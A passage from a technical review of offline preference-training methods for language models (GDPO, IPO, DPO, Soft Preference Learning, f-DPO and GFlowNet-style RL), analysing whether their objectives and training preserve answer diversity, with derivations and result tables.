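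The stopping factor is too weak to prevent this. With γ = 0.5, it multiplies the reward by at most e ≈ 2.7. If the reference policy stops after one prefix with probability 0.9 and after another with probability 0.001, a ratio of 900 to 1, the factor favours the first by only 2.2 to 1.

The trained models mostly wrote short, readable English. Perhaps the code used the probability of the whole response, or perhaps a single pass of training from the reference policy left them far from the target.

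A workable reward is easy to write down. The reference part would be the sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens so far plus log π_ref(stop|s_k). The reference policy then has zero loss when there are no preferences. For the preference part, suppose that losing a comparison lowers the log-reward by a finite amount c. If the same responses appeared in many comparisons, the squared loss would average their log-rewards, and a sufficiently flexible policy would end at

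π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(c·w(y))

where w(y) is the share of its comparisons that y wins. This is the IPO target with τ = 1/c. A repaired GDPO would therefore have the same kind of target as one of its own baselines.

GDPO and IPO could still differ in the strength of their preference signals. IPO's listed setting for dialogue is τ = 0.1, at which win rates can change the odds between two responses by a factor of up to about 22,000. If GDPO's code replaced 0 with 0.01, c would be 0.92 at α = 5, and the largest possible factor would be 2.5. A GDPO model could then be more varied than an IPO model simply because its preference signal was much weaker. But a signal that weak should leave the model about as varied as the reference policy, and the GDPO model was considerably more varied than that.

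Kwon and colleagues' motivation for GDPO does not identify the target either. They describe GDPO as directly solving a version of the RLHF objective that maximises the average probability that y beats y′, minus the KL penalty, with both responses sampled from the policy. By symmetry, this average is one half for every policy, so only the KL penalty depends on the policy, and the reference policy is optimal. IPO avoids this problem by comparing the policy's responses with those of a fixed distribution.

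### Gaps that the recorded responses leave

Even with a correct reward, the offline loss would not fully determine the policy. Each equation connects the probability of the next token with the probabilities of stopping before and after it, and several combinations of these probabilities can satisfy the equation.

Suppose the dataset contains only "Go now", and the rewards are 2 for "Go" and 3 for "Go now". The loss is zero whenever the model is 1.5 times as likely to add "now" after "Go" as to stop there. The correct policy from the earlier example meets this condition, but so does a policy that stops 10% of the time, adds "now" 15% of the time and adds "home" 75% of the time instead of the correct 17%. DPO's loss similarly doesn't determine how likely the model is to produce responses that are missing from the dataset.

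The printed loss also has no term for the choice of the first token, because its sum begins with the step from the first token to the second. In a chat answer, that choice often determines what follows, for example whether the answer opens with an apology or a question. Training can change the first token's probabilities only through weights shared with later tokens.

### Diversity in dialogue

Kwon and colleagues fully fine-tuned 2022 OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. For dialogue, they used 170,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) dataset. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's reference answers, so a 50% win rate means the models' answers were, on average, about as good as the references. They measured diversity as Sentence-BERT embedding distance, which is multiplied by 100 here.

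The baselines were the supervised model, PPO, DPO, IPO and three offline losses that use no reference policy: CPO, SLiC and ORPO. The table gives the average answer length at temperature 1.0 and answer diversity at three temperatures.

| Method | Tokens per answer | Diversity at T = 0.6 | at T = 0.8 | at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 75 | 40.4 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 80 | 38.1 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
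| DPO | 176 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 35.3 |
| IPO | 248 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| CPO | 278 | 41.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 |
| SLiC | 270 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 55.4 |
| ORPO | 80 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 52.6 |
| GDPO | 69 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 69.0 |

At every temperature, GDPO produced the most diverse answers and led DPO by a wide margin. Even at T = 0.6, its answers were more diverse than those of DPO and IPO at T = 1.0.

Answer length does not seem to explain the differences in variety. Short answers might vary more in embedding distance because they contain less shared material, and GDPO's answers were the shortest. But the supervised model's answers were almost as short and much less varied than GDPO's. CPO's answers were the longest, yet they were far more varied than DPO's.

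GDPO's lead over the other methods is less consistent. At T = 0.8, it is 1.2 points ahead of CPO and 2.8 ahead of the supervised model. Between T = 0.8 and T = 1.0, its score rises by 19 points, while no other method gains more than 8.2. One possible reason is that GDPO gave too much probability to unlikely tokens, which lower temperatures largely suppress. The gaps in the offline loss would permit this, but the paper reports no token probabilities that could confirm it.

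Models trained with CPO, SLiC and ORPO on the same preference pairs produced outputs about as varied as those of the supervised model. Only DPO and IPO led to low diversity in this comparison, so a GFlowNet objective was not needed to avoid it.

### Quality at the same diversity

A user who wants more variety from a DPO model can simply raise the sampling temperature. Kwon and colleagues tested this alternative on the dialogue data:

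| Model | Temperature | Win rate (± standard error) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8% ± 1.91 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7% ± 1.78 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6% ± 13.2 | 50.8 |
| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7% ± 9.03 | 69.0 |

At a sampling temperature of 1.5, DPO's text degenerated but was still much less diverse than GDPO's. This is the best evidence that GDPO does more than flatten the next-token distribution, as a higher temperature would.

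However, the standard error of GDPO's win rate is so large that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 61%. GDPO's answers could have been much worse than DPO's or slightly better. The size of the error is also odd. If the judgements were independent, a standard error of 1.91 points would correspond to about 680 comparisons, and an error of 9.03 points would correspond to about 30. Both models presumably answered the same prompts, so the extra uncertainty probably comes from large differences between repeated rounds of sampling.

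Comparing models with equal diversity would be more useful. GDPO at T = 0.6 scored 42.4 for diversity, almost the same as DPO at T = 1.2. If GDPO's win rate at T = 0.6 were clearly above DPO's 46.7%, GDPO would have the better trade-off between quality and diversity, but Kwon and colleagues do not report that win rate.

The GDPO paper also lists only one value of β for DPO on each task, 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summaries. A DPO model with a higher β might have stayed closer to the more varied supervised model and closed part of the gap with GDPO. Varying α and β across several runs would have shown whether GDPO is better than DPO at a given strength of preference training or just moved less far towards the preferences.

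### What the samples contain

GDPO scored 14.4 points higher on diversity than the supervised model, its reference policy. Preference learning removes bad answers, so it should not usually make a model more varied than its starting point. It can do so if the starting model strongly favours one kind of answer that people dislike. Sampling unlikely tokens more often would also raise the diversity score, even if the answers made less sense.

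The paper's sample answers partly support the less flattering explanation. Asked where to dump an old sofa, the GDPO model began one of its three answers with "Ah, we did make it way back here" and never named a place. But it also reasonably suggested renting a truck and contacting a waste company. The other methods' answers also contain a lot of nonsense, as expected from models of this size.

The same examples show that the diversity score can be misleading. PPO scored highest on the sofa question, at 91.7, but its three answers were a question, a confused expression of sympathy and an apology for having no advice. On a question about remembering passwords, SLiC scored highest, at 64.5, probably because one of its three answers drifted into an abusive passage about an ethnic group.

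For a user who reports feeling better when drunk, Kwon and colleagues consider the GDPO answers more attentive to emotional causes than those of DPO and IPO. One GDPO answer asks how the user would feel when drinking less, which fits their reading. Another refers to pressure from other people to drink, which the user had not mentioned. A few selected samples cannot establish whether the extra variety is useful, and the study has no human evaluation or count of distinct good answers.

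### Weaker results on summaries

Kwon and colleagues also trained the models on the TL;DR dataset, which has 90,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries. They had GPT-4 choose the better summary, using one prompt that included conciseness as a criterion and one that didn't. GDPO's outputs were again more varied overall, but they report that it struggled on this task. They suggest that consistency matters more than diversity in summarisation.

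That explanation is plausible, since two summaries of one post should mostly contain the same facts. A summary that differs from the others may be wrong. For example, one post is about a woman who has just broken up with her boyfriend and meets a homeless man who encourages her. In one GDPO summary, the man tells her how much he loves her, a detail that appears in neither the reference summary nor any other method's samples.

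The published examples do not show GDPO's advantage in diversity either. SLiC has the highest score on two of the three posts with sample summaries, and the supervised model has the highest on the third. Three posts are too few to contradict the average, but they suggest that GDPO's lead on summaries is too small or inconsistent to notice on a typical post.

### Later offline methods

There seems to be no published replication of GDPO, either on OPT or on a current model. Kwon and colleagues note that online GFlowNet training may work better for some tasks. Later work such as *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) and *PosteriorBench* (2026) uses fresh samples from the model, so it doesn't test whether a fixed set of preferences is enough.

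*LLMdoctor* (2026) is the closest offline successor to GDPO. Shen, Mao and colleagues train a small "doctor" model on preference pairs and use it to guide text generation by a large frozen "patient" model. Their method assigns finite rewards to individual tokens, unlike GDPO's formula as printed.

To get these rewards, they prompt the patient model once to be helpful and accurate and once to be less helpful and leave out critical information. They compare the probabilities the model gives each token of a recorded response under the two prompts. Tokens with a large difference count as important. Important tokens get a positive reward in the chosen response and a negative one in the rejected response, and all others get zero.

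The doctor model learns through subtrajectory balance, with the flow through a prefix s defined as

F(s) = Q(s)·V(s)

Q comes from the token rewards, and V is a learned value. As printed, the balance condition does not single out any policy, because setting V(s) = π(s)/Q(s) satisfies every balance equation whatever probability π(s) the policy gives to each prefix. A second loss adds preference information by requiring V to be higher, by a fixed margin, for a preferred next token than for a worse one. The two losses favour some policies over others, but they do not define a distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to a given reward.

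With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 300 HH prompts, GPT-4o preferred the guided model's answer to DPO's 57.8% of the time and DPO's answer 35.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. The guided model's diversity score fell from 0.47 to 0.34 without the subtrajectory balance loss, so that loss contributed to variety even though it cannot determine the target by itself. Shen and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter doctor to guide a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. The guided model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for a 70-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned with DPO.

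These results cover a newer and larger set of models than GDPO's, but they do not validate GDPO, which was not among the baselines. The final text also comes from combining the doctor's token probabilities with the frozen model's, so the frozen model may account for some of the variety.

Other offline GFlowNet methods address parts of the same problem outside preference training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Proxy*, infer rewards for single steps from recorded trajectories when no reward model is available. *Improving LLM-Based Recommenders with Conservative Generative Flow Networks* penalises flow to sequences without support in the data. On three Amazon datasets, this brought the recommender's output closer to the target distribution than earlier GFlowNet methods had. Such a penalty would apply directly to the example in which GDPO's loss allows "Go home" to take 75%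 of the probability after "Go". It might also remove good answers missing from the dataset, which would matter more in open-ended writing than in recommending products from a fixed catalogue.

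## Whether training reaches a reward-proportional distribution

GX-Chen and colleagues gave a small Qwen model the same reward for writing 1 or 2. The regularised optimum included both numbers, but in almost every run the model ended up writing only one of them, so a broad target helps only if training reaches it. Most research on this question uses online training, in which the model learns from its own samples. Some causes of collapse depend on this sampling and do not affect DPO, while others are worse on a fixed dataset.

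### Frequent outcomes become more frequent

Sinha, Elango and Liu argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximising average reward favours whatever the policy already does most. They analyse a policy that picks one of a few outcomes. Each outcome i has an adjustable score z_i, and its probability p_i is proportional to e^(z_i). Its advantage a_i is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, then

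dz_i/dt = p_i·a_i

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

The factor p_i appears because an outcome contributes to an update only when the policy samples it. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more frequent one gains probability faster, so the policy samples it even more often. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, even between equally good outcomes.

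The formula is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because advantages do not stay constant. If all outcomes have the same reward, all advantages are zero and nothing changes. Now take two good outcomes with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0 and probability q. The average reward is 1 − q, so each good outcome has an advantage of only q. The ratio between them drifts at the rate q·(p₁ − p₂), which fades as the bad outcome disappears. Solving the equations from a start of 33%, 17% and 50% gives:

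| Probability of the bad outcome | Training time (arbitrary units) | Ratio of the two good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 62 | 9.7 |
| 0.1% | 540 | 28 |
| 0.01% | 5,100 | 88 |

In the later rows, ten times as much training roughly triples the ratio, so it grows roughly as the square root of training time, not exponentially. This is still a serious loss of variety, but most of the loss comes from removing the last few errors, so stopping early would preserve a lot of variety.

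The theorem also covers only the objective without a penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that it holds with KL regularisation as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding a penalty changes the objective. The penalty moves the ratio between the two good outcomes back towards its value under the reference policy. This effect is weak at small β, so a run may end long before the ratio recovers.

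DPO's gradient does not contain the factor p_i. For a policy with one adjustable score per outcome, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which depends only on the implicit rewards. If both good outcomes beat the bad one in the same number of comparisons, their scores rise together and the ratio of their probabilities stays at 2 however long training lasts.

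DPO's result depends instead on how often a response appears in the dataset. If one good response beats a bad one in ten comparisons and another good response beats it in only one, both implicit reward gaps grow without limit, but the first ends up larger by log 10. This multiplies the ratio of the two good responses' probabilities by 10^(1/β), which is 10 at β = 1 and ten billion at β = 0.1. Reaching this limit takes very long training and unanimous labels, since divided labels keep both gaps finite.

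### Dividing the reward by the probability

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the outcome's current probability. The gradient treats that probability as a constant, so the factor p_i cancels:

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i·Σ r_k

The right side is zero when p_i = r_i/Σ r_k, which is reward-proportional sampling. The paper proves that a policy with one score per outcome converges to this distribution if no reward is negative. In the example, the two good outcomes would approach 50% each.

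The same expression is the gradient of Σ r_i·log p_i, so the update amounts to supervised learning on a dataset that contains each outcome in proportion to its reward. One could therefore train towards this distribution offline from a list of distinct outcomes and their scores. But the scores would need a meaningful zero point, which rewards learned from comparisons lack, and the list would have to include the good answers the model should keep.

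IPS-GRPO estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in the group of samples that GRPO draws for each prompt, so it needs a rule for deciding when two responses have the same outcome. If every distinct text counted as its own outcome, nearly all counts would be one, and the scaling would change almost nothing. Stories or essays would first need a classifier that groups them into modes.

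One test uses an n-dimensional grid with 2^n equally good high-reward regions. The policy starts in a corner, moves one step at a time and decides where to stop. For n = 2, the distance from the target distribution was 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL, which each settled on a single region, and 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. For n = 4, it was 0.00052 for GRPO and FlowRL and 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO, so even with its correction IPS-GRPO was still about 70% as far from the target as the others. These figures are probably averages per grid cell, since a policy stuck on one of four equal regions would have a total distance of at least 1.5.

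FlowRL's failure on the grid may not carry over to text, because its published loss has no backward policy, which the grid needs but text does not. Without one, the loss would favour cells that more routes lead to. In a second grid test, 35 routes led to one good outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. By the end of training, GRPO chose the first nearly all the time, while IPS-GRPO chose both at similar rates. Story plots differ in a similar way, since some have many more acceptable wordings than others.

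The evidence from language models comes from HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have complete lists of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some observations. Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B with a reward of 1 for any valid answer and measured how many of the valid answers its samples covered:

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
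| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These differences are large and are averaged over five random seeds. However, the table has no row for the model before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show whether GRPO lost valid answers or never found them. The correction is also sensitive to its settings. Coverage of causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to the 43.9% in the table across 15 combinations of group size and scaling limit, though even the worst setting was slightly ahead of GRPO.

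### Replacing the learned partition function

FlowRL trains a three-layer network to predict log Z for each prompt while it trains the policy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether this network helps by replacing its output with random numbers. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 36.2%, so the network did not help.

Their explanation is that the policy starts from a well-trained language model and needs only small changes, whereas the new network has to learn log Z from scratch in the same few hundred updates. The new network's errors also make training unstable. In one FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while in the GRPO and GFlowRL runs it never reached 7.

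Random values of log Z do less harm when the policy learns from its own samples than when it trains on a fixed dataset. An error of c in log Z adds 2c·∇log π(y|x) to the gradient for each response, and the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. On a fixed dataset, that average is generally not zero, and an estimate that is too high would push down the probability of every recorded response, good or bad. The finding that noise can replace Z therefore does not apply to offline training.

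GFlowRL instead estimates log Z as Fawkes and Hartford do, by averaging r/β − log(π/π_ref) over a group of responses to one prompt. The expected value of this average is log Z − KL(π‖π*), so the estimate is too low on average until the policy π reaches its target π*. In the toy case at β = 1, the estimate would average 1.28 under the reference policy, while the true value is 1.45. The estimate needs no extra network, and it stays on the same scale as the other terms in the loss.

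This gives the same gradient as minimising the variance of the implied log Z, the method from the paper on scheduling, as long as the policy has not changed since it produced the samples. But Liu and colleagues report that training with the variance loss barely improved on the untrained model. GFlowRL's better results must then depend on other parts of the method. One candidate is its clipping of large residuals. Removing the clipping lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%.

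The batch estimate would also work with stored responses if each prompt had several with known scores, which preference pairs lack.

FlowRL also had trouble with slightly outdated samples. When Zhu and colleagues stopped reweighting them, the 7B model's average accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%. The size of the drop is surprising, because trajectory balance should not need the reweighting and clipping keeps the weights near 1. This is a reason for caution about using the loss on data from other models.

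### Accuracy and variety in FlowRL and GFlowRL

Both methods scored higher than standard reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.5% | 75.8% | did not converge | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.3% | 82.4% | did not converge | 83.4% |

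On Qwen2.5-32B, FlowRL reached 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO.

Higher accuracy does not imply greater variety. These studies measured variety directly only by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much solutions to the same problem differed. Liu and colleagues report 1.15 for PPO, 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL. In an earlier comparison, Zhu and colleagues found that FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. Their language model rated all solutions to problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, on which FlowRL's models were right at most 24% of the time, so much of the variety may have been in wrong solutions.

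Coverage is a better test, because only correct answers count. Here are the results for a 7B model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Method | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7% | 49.5% | 18.8 points |
| PPO | 35.1% | 54.5% | 19.4 points |
| GRPO | 32.8% | 52.3% | 19.6 points |
| FlowRL | 37.4% | 56.3% | 18.8 points |
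| GFlowRL | 38.6% | 58.1% | 19.4 points |

FlowRL and GFlowRL solved the most problems, but their gains over 16 attempts were about the same as their gains on a single attempt. If their programs had also been more usefully varied, one would expect the gains over 16 attempts to be larger.

Any extra variety is also unlikely to come from a broader target, because GFlowRL, like FlowRL, divides log-probabilities by response length. Liu and colleagues call the effect of this division mild when all responses have similar lengths, but it still multiplies the strength of the reward by the number of tokens. When answers are hundreds of tokens long and each is either right or wrong, the target is therefore practically the reference policy with the wrong answers removed. Penalised reinforcement learning has the same target when β is small.

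### Targets that the model cannot express

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this distribution the filtered model. Of all policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference policy, and the regularised optimum approaches it as β goes to zero.

The regularised optimum can be highly accurate without a tiny β. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the optimum is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β to 0.001 barely improves this accuracy but can make training much worse.

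Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. The reference policy produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained policy, a bigram model, chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. When it picks the last token, it no longer knows the first, so it cannot express the filtered model. Training used exact gradients, with no sampling noise:

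| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the model's limits. The model can easily memorise one valid sequence but cannot reproduce the right spread of sequences, and at small β the objective rewards validity above everything else.

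However, the model's limits explain only the drop from nine valid sequences to three. The further drop to one is a failure of training. A bigram model that is always valid can produce at most three different sequences, because each middle token must always go with the same first and last token. One such policy starts and ends with 0 and chooses the middle token freely, which gives 000, 010 and 020. If it produces them in their original proportions, it is just as valid as always answering 000 and closer to the reference policy, so it scores higher at every positive β.

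In support of this, Dymetman observed that a model that could express the filtered model exactly also collapsed at small β when training began from the reference policy. Starting instead from a solution for a larger β substantially reduced the collapse, so lowering β gradually may help.

Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model avoids the collapse. The best bigram policy by that measure keeps far more variety, but it produces a valid sequence only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference policy. This approach can be used offline by sampling from the reference policy once, discarding the wrong answers and using supervised learning on the rest. A model with limited capacity still loses either variety or accuracy.

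### Low loss with missing modes

GFlowNet training can also lose modes while its loss is low. Suppose two responses, A and B, have equal rewards, but the policy produces B only 1% of the time. With the best-fitting log Z, the average trajectory balance loss on the policy's own samples is 0.21. If B's probability falls to one in a million, the loss drops to 0.0002, although the policy is much further from the target. The loss drops because the policy almost never samples B, which outweighs the growth in B's residual.

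Dall'Antonia and colleagues distinguish two ways of reducing this average: correcting errors in the sampled responses, and sampling responses with large errors less often. Standard GFlowNet training omits the part of the gradient responsible for the second, but it still cannot correct errors in regions it rarely samples. Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, further raises the probability of sampled responses when that probability is too low. They report faster convergence and better exploration than with standard trajectory balance on several benchmarks.

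An offline policy cannot lower its loss by changing the data. If a dataset contained A and B equally often, the loss would rise from 5.3 to 48 as B's probability fell from 1% to one in a million, and training would correct the error. If B were missing from the data, the loss would be zero at either probability, and no amount of training would restore B's probability.

Hu and colleagues' bound on the sum of the forward and reverse KL applies to both situations. When B has a probability of one in a million and the policy trains on its own samples, the coverage factor K is 500,000. The loss is tiny, but the bound is 9.8 and the true sum is 6.9. When B is missing from the data, K is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the sum.

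A model's weights can correct some errors but not others, and the gradient reflects only the errors they can correct. Training can therefore stop improving, with a gradient of zero, while the policy is still far from its target. This does not happen when the policy has a separate parameter for every choice.

For training on a fixed data distribution, Hu and colleagues prove that the expected loss after T steps is at most a constant times

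ε² + 1/T

where ε measures the errors that the model cannot correct. With good coverage, the sum of the two KL divergences shrinks at least as fast as ε + 1/√T. Once T is large, halving the part that training can remove takes about four times as many steps, and the part due to ε remains. Online training needs a further condition, that the sampling distribution does not change too quickly. Hu and colleagues note that coverage and the other assumptions still need checking for neural networks, so the rates do not predict how a particular language model will behave.

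*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) describes two forms of collapse in language models trained with GFlowNets. Prefix collapse means that most samples share the same opening, and length bias means that they are systematically too short or too long. The paper identifies two causes. The first is that the reward arrives only at the end of a response, so training gets little information about whether the first tokens were good choices. The second is that many methods train on a store of earlier samples, which becomes less varied over time.

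The proposed loss, RapTB, passes information about final rewards back to the prefixes that led to them. SubM refreshes the stored samples, selecting for high reward, variety and a range of lengths. In tests with models of up to 32 billion parameters, combining the two improved the quality and diversity of generated molecules and expressions.

A fixed preference dataset cannot become narrower during training, but any bias in the openings or lengths of its responses remains. GDPO's loss is especially weak on openings because it has no term for the first token. An offline method could borrow SubM's idea by selecting a varied subset of the recorded responses before training, but it could not add openings missing from the dataset.

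## Offline losses that change the diversity of the target

Several methods broaden DPO's target by changing either the loss or the preference pairs, while keeping the fixed dataset, frozen reference policy and supervised training. None of them needs a partition function or rewards for prefixes.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference policy

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), with which Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty in two, gives entropy the weight α and the reference policy the weight β:

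E[r(x,y)] + α · H(π) + β · Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

With α = β, this is the ordinary penalised objective. In general, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x,y)/α)

Solving for the reward gives α log π* − β log π_ref plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, as it does for DPO, and leaves the loss

L_SPL(π) = −E[log σ(α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

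This loss uses the same four log-probabilities per triple as DPO, so a training step costs the same. If a share p of raters prefers y to the only alternative, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

At α = 1, the exponent on p is 1, and the policy reproduces the raters' shares, weighted by the reference policy raised to the power β. For an 80–20 split between two responses with equal reference probabilities, the weighting has no effect:

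| α | Odds in favour of the majority's choice | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the reference policy gave the majority's choice a probability of only 10%, the result at α = 1 would be 76% with β = 0.1 and 31% with β = 1. A small β therefore keeps the policy close to the raters' shares. In the toy case with responses A to D, α = 1 and β = 0.1 give 41.1%, 37.2%, 16.6% and 5.2%, nearly the same as the preference-matching policy.

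SPL does not remove DPO's tendency to overfit, because unanimous comparisons still favour an unlimited gap at any α.

### Temperature for whole responses

SPL's optimum is DPO's optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled to sum to one. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. They argue that it degrades text less than ordinary sampling temperature because it never changes which of two responses is more likely.

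Suppose a DPO model answers "No" 40% of the time and stops. Otherwise it opens with "Yes" and continues sensibly nine times out of ten. The remaining tenth is split evenly among 100 garbled continuations. Here is the effect of a temperature of 2:

| Answer | Original | Applied to each token | Applied to whole responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the sensible continuation | 54% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
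| "No" | 40% | 44.9% | 16.6% |
| All garbled answers together | 6% | 42.3% | 64.2% |

Global temperature preserves the order of the two sensible answers, but it gives the garbled answers more probability in total. Each garbled answer is unlikely, but there are a hundred of them, and real models can produce far more.

SPL models nevertheless stayed mostly readable at a global temperature of 11, while DPO's text became incoherent at token-level temperatures not far above 1. A likely reason is that training does not reach the target, whose shape cannot explain this result. The loss compares only recorded responses, few of which are garbled, so it does little to raise the probability of garbled text. SPL may therefore stay coherent because of the same incomplete coverage that allows DPO to drift.

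Early in training, SPL also emphasises different pairs from DPO. At the reference policy, the weight of a pair is

σ((α − β) · log[π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)])

DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at this point. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, SPL gives a pair a weight of 0.88 if the loser is e²⁰ times as likely as the winner, and 0.12 in the reverse case. SPL's first updates therefore come mostly from pairs in which a rare response was preferred to a common one.

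### Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B

For the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained small adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct with the HH preference data and β = 0.1. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 unseen prompts and combined three measures of diversity with three of quality. The diversity measures were embedding distance and two ratings by a language model, one for logical disagreement and one for varied content. The quality measures were win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, the score from a separately trained reward model, and the answers' likelihood under the reference policy.

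SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens. But SPL needs a separate training run for each level of diversity, while a user can change the sampling temperature at any time.

The mathematics experiments started from a supervised Mistral-7B model and used UltraFeedback. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts:

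| Model | GSM8K, hard | GSM8K, medium | MATH, hard | MATH, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8% | 85.3% | 28.0% | 69.1% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 80.2% | 30.6% | 62.7% |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 63.9% | 21.3% | 46.9% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 58.3% | 81.1% | 29.2% | 62.0% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 43.1% | 74.4% | 31.9% | 67.0% |

SPL helped on hard problems but hurt on medium ones, where DPO already had a good chance of success. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL's best setting needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result after 128. Part of this gain came from repeating fewer solutions. In a batch of 128, 30% to 40% of solutions were duplicates, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

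The comparison with DPO at a token temperature of 1.1 is much closer. SPL's best setting, which differs between the two datasets, leads by 4.2 points on hard GSM8K problems and 1.3 on hard MATH problems. The experiment used only 200 problems from each dataset, so the lead on MATH amounts to three problems at most. When both methods also used min-p, a rule that discards tokens far less likely than the most likely one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems.

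These gains have little to do with proportional representation, because a global temperature of 1.2 means α = 0.12, and at that value an 80% majority still gets more than 99.99% of the probability.

SPL also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO made the model less well calibrated than its supervised starting point, while SPL with a higher global temperature made it better calibrated at similar accuracy. But each answer on these tests is a single letter, so adjusting the ordinary sampling temperature could make the same correction without new training.

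### Other divergences from the reference policy

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, had earlier replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance. Any convex function f with f(1) = 0 defines an f-divergence:

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Writing u for π/π_ref, the reward at the optimum is β·f′(u) plus a constant for each prompt, where f′ is the derivative of f. The loss, f-DPO, is therefore

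L(π) = −E[log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l))]

For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives DPO. The derivation requires every response to have positive probability at the optimum. Otherwise the constraint that probabilities cannot be negative adds a term that differs between responses and does not cancel. Forward KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and χPO's mixture of chi-squared and KL meet this requirement, but chi-squared divergence alone does not.

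*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents f-DPO as a remedy for the lower diversity that it attributes to mode-seeking reverse KL. The targets give limited support to this. The third column below shows what happens to a 20% minority's choice at β = 0.1 when both responses start out equally likely. The last two columns are results that Wang and colleagues obtained by training Pythia-2.8B on the HH data and sampling 25 answers per prompt. (The 0.5 in the third row is a parameter of that divergence, unrelated to SPL's α.)

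| Penalty | f′(u) | Minority's choice at the optimum | Accuracy | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 0.0001% | 67.2% | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log[2u/(1 + u)] | 0.00003% | 66.8% | 0.159 |
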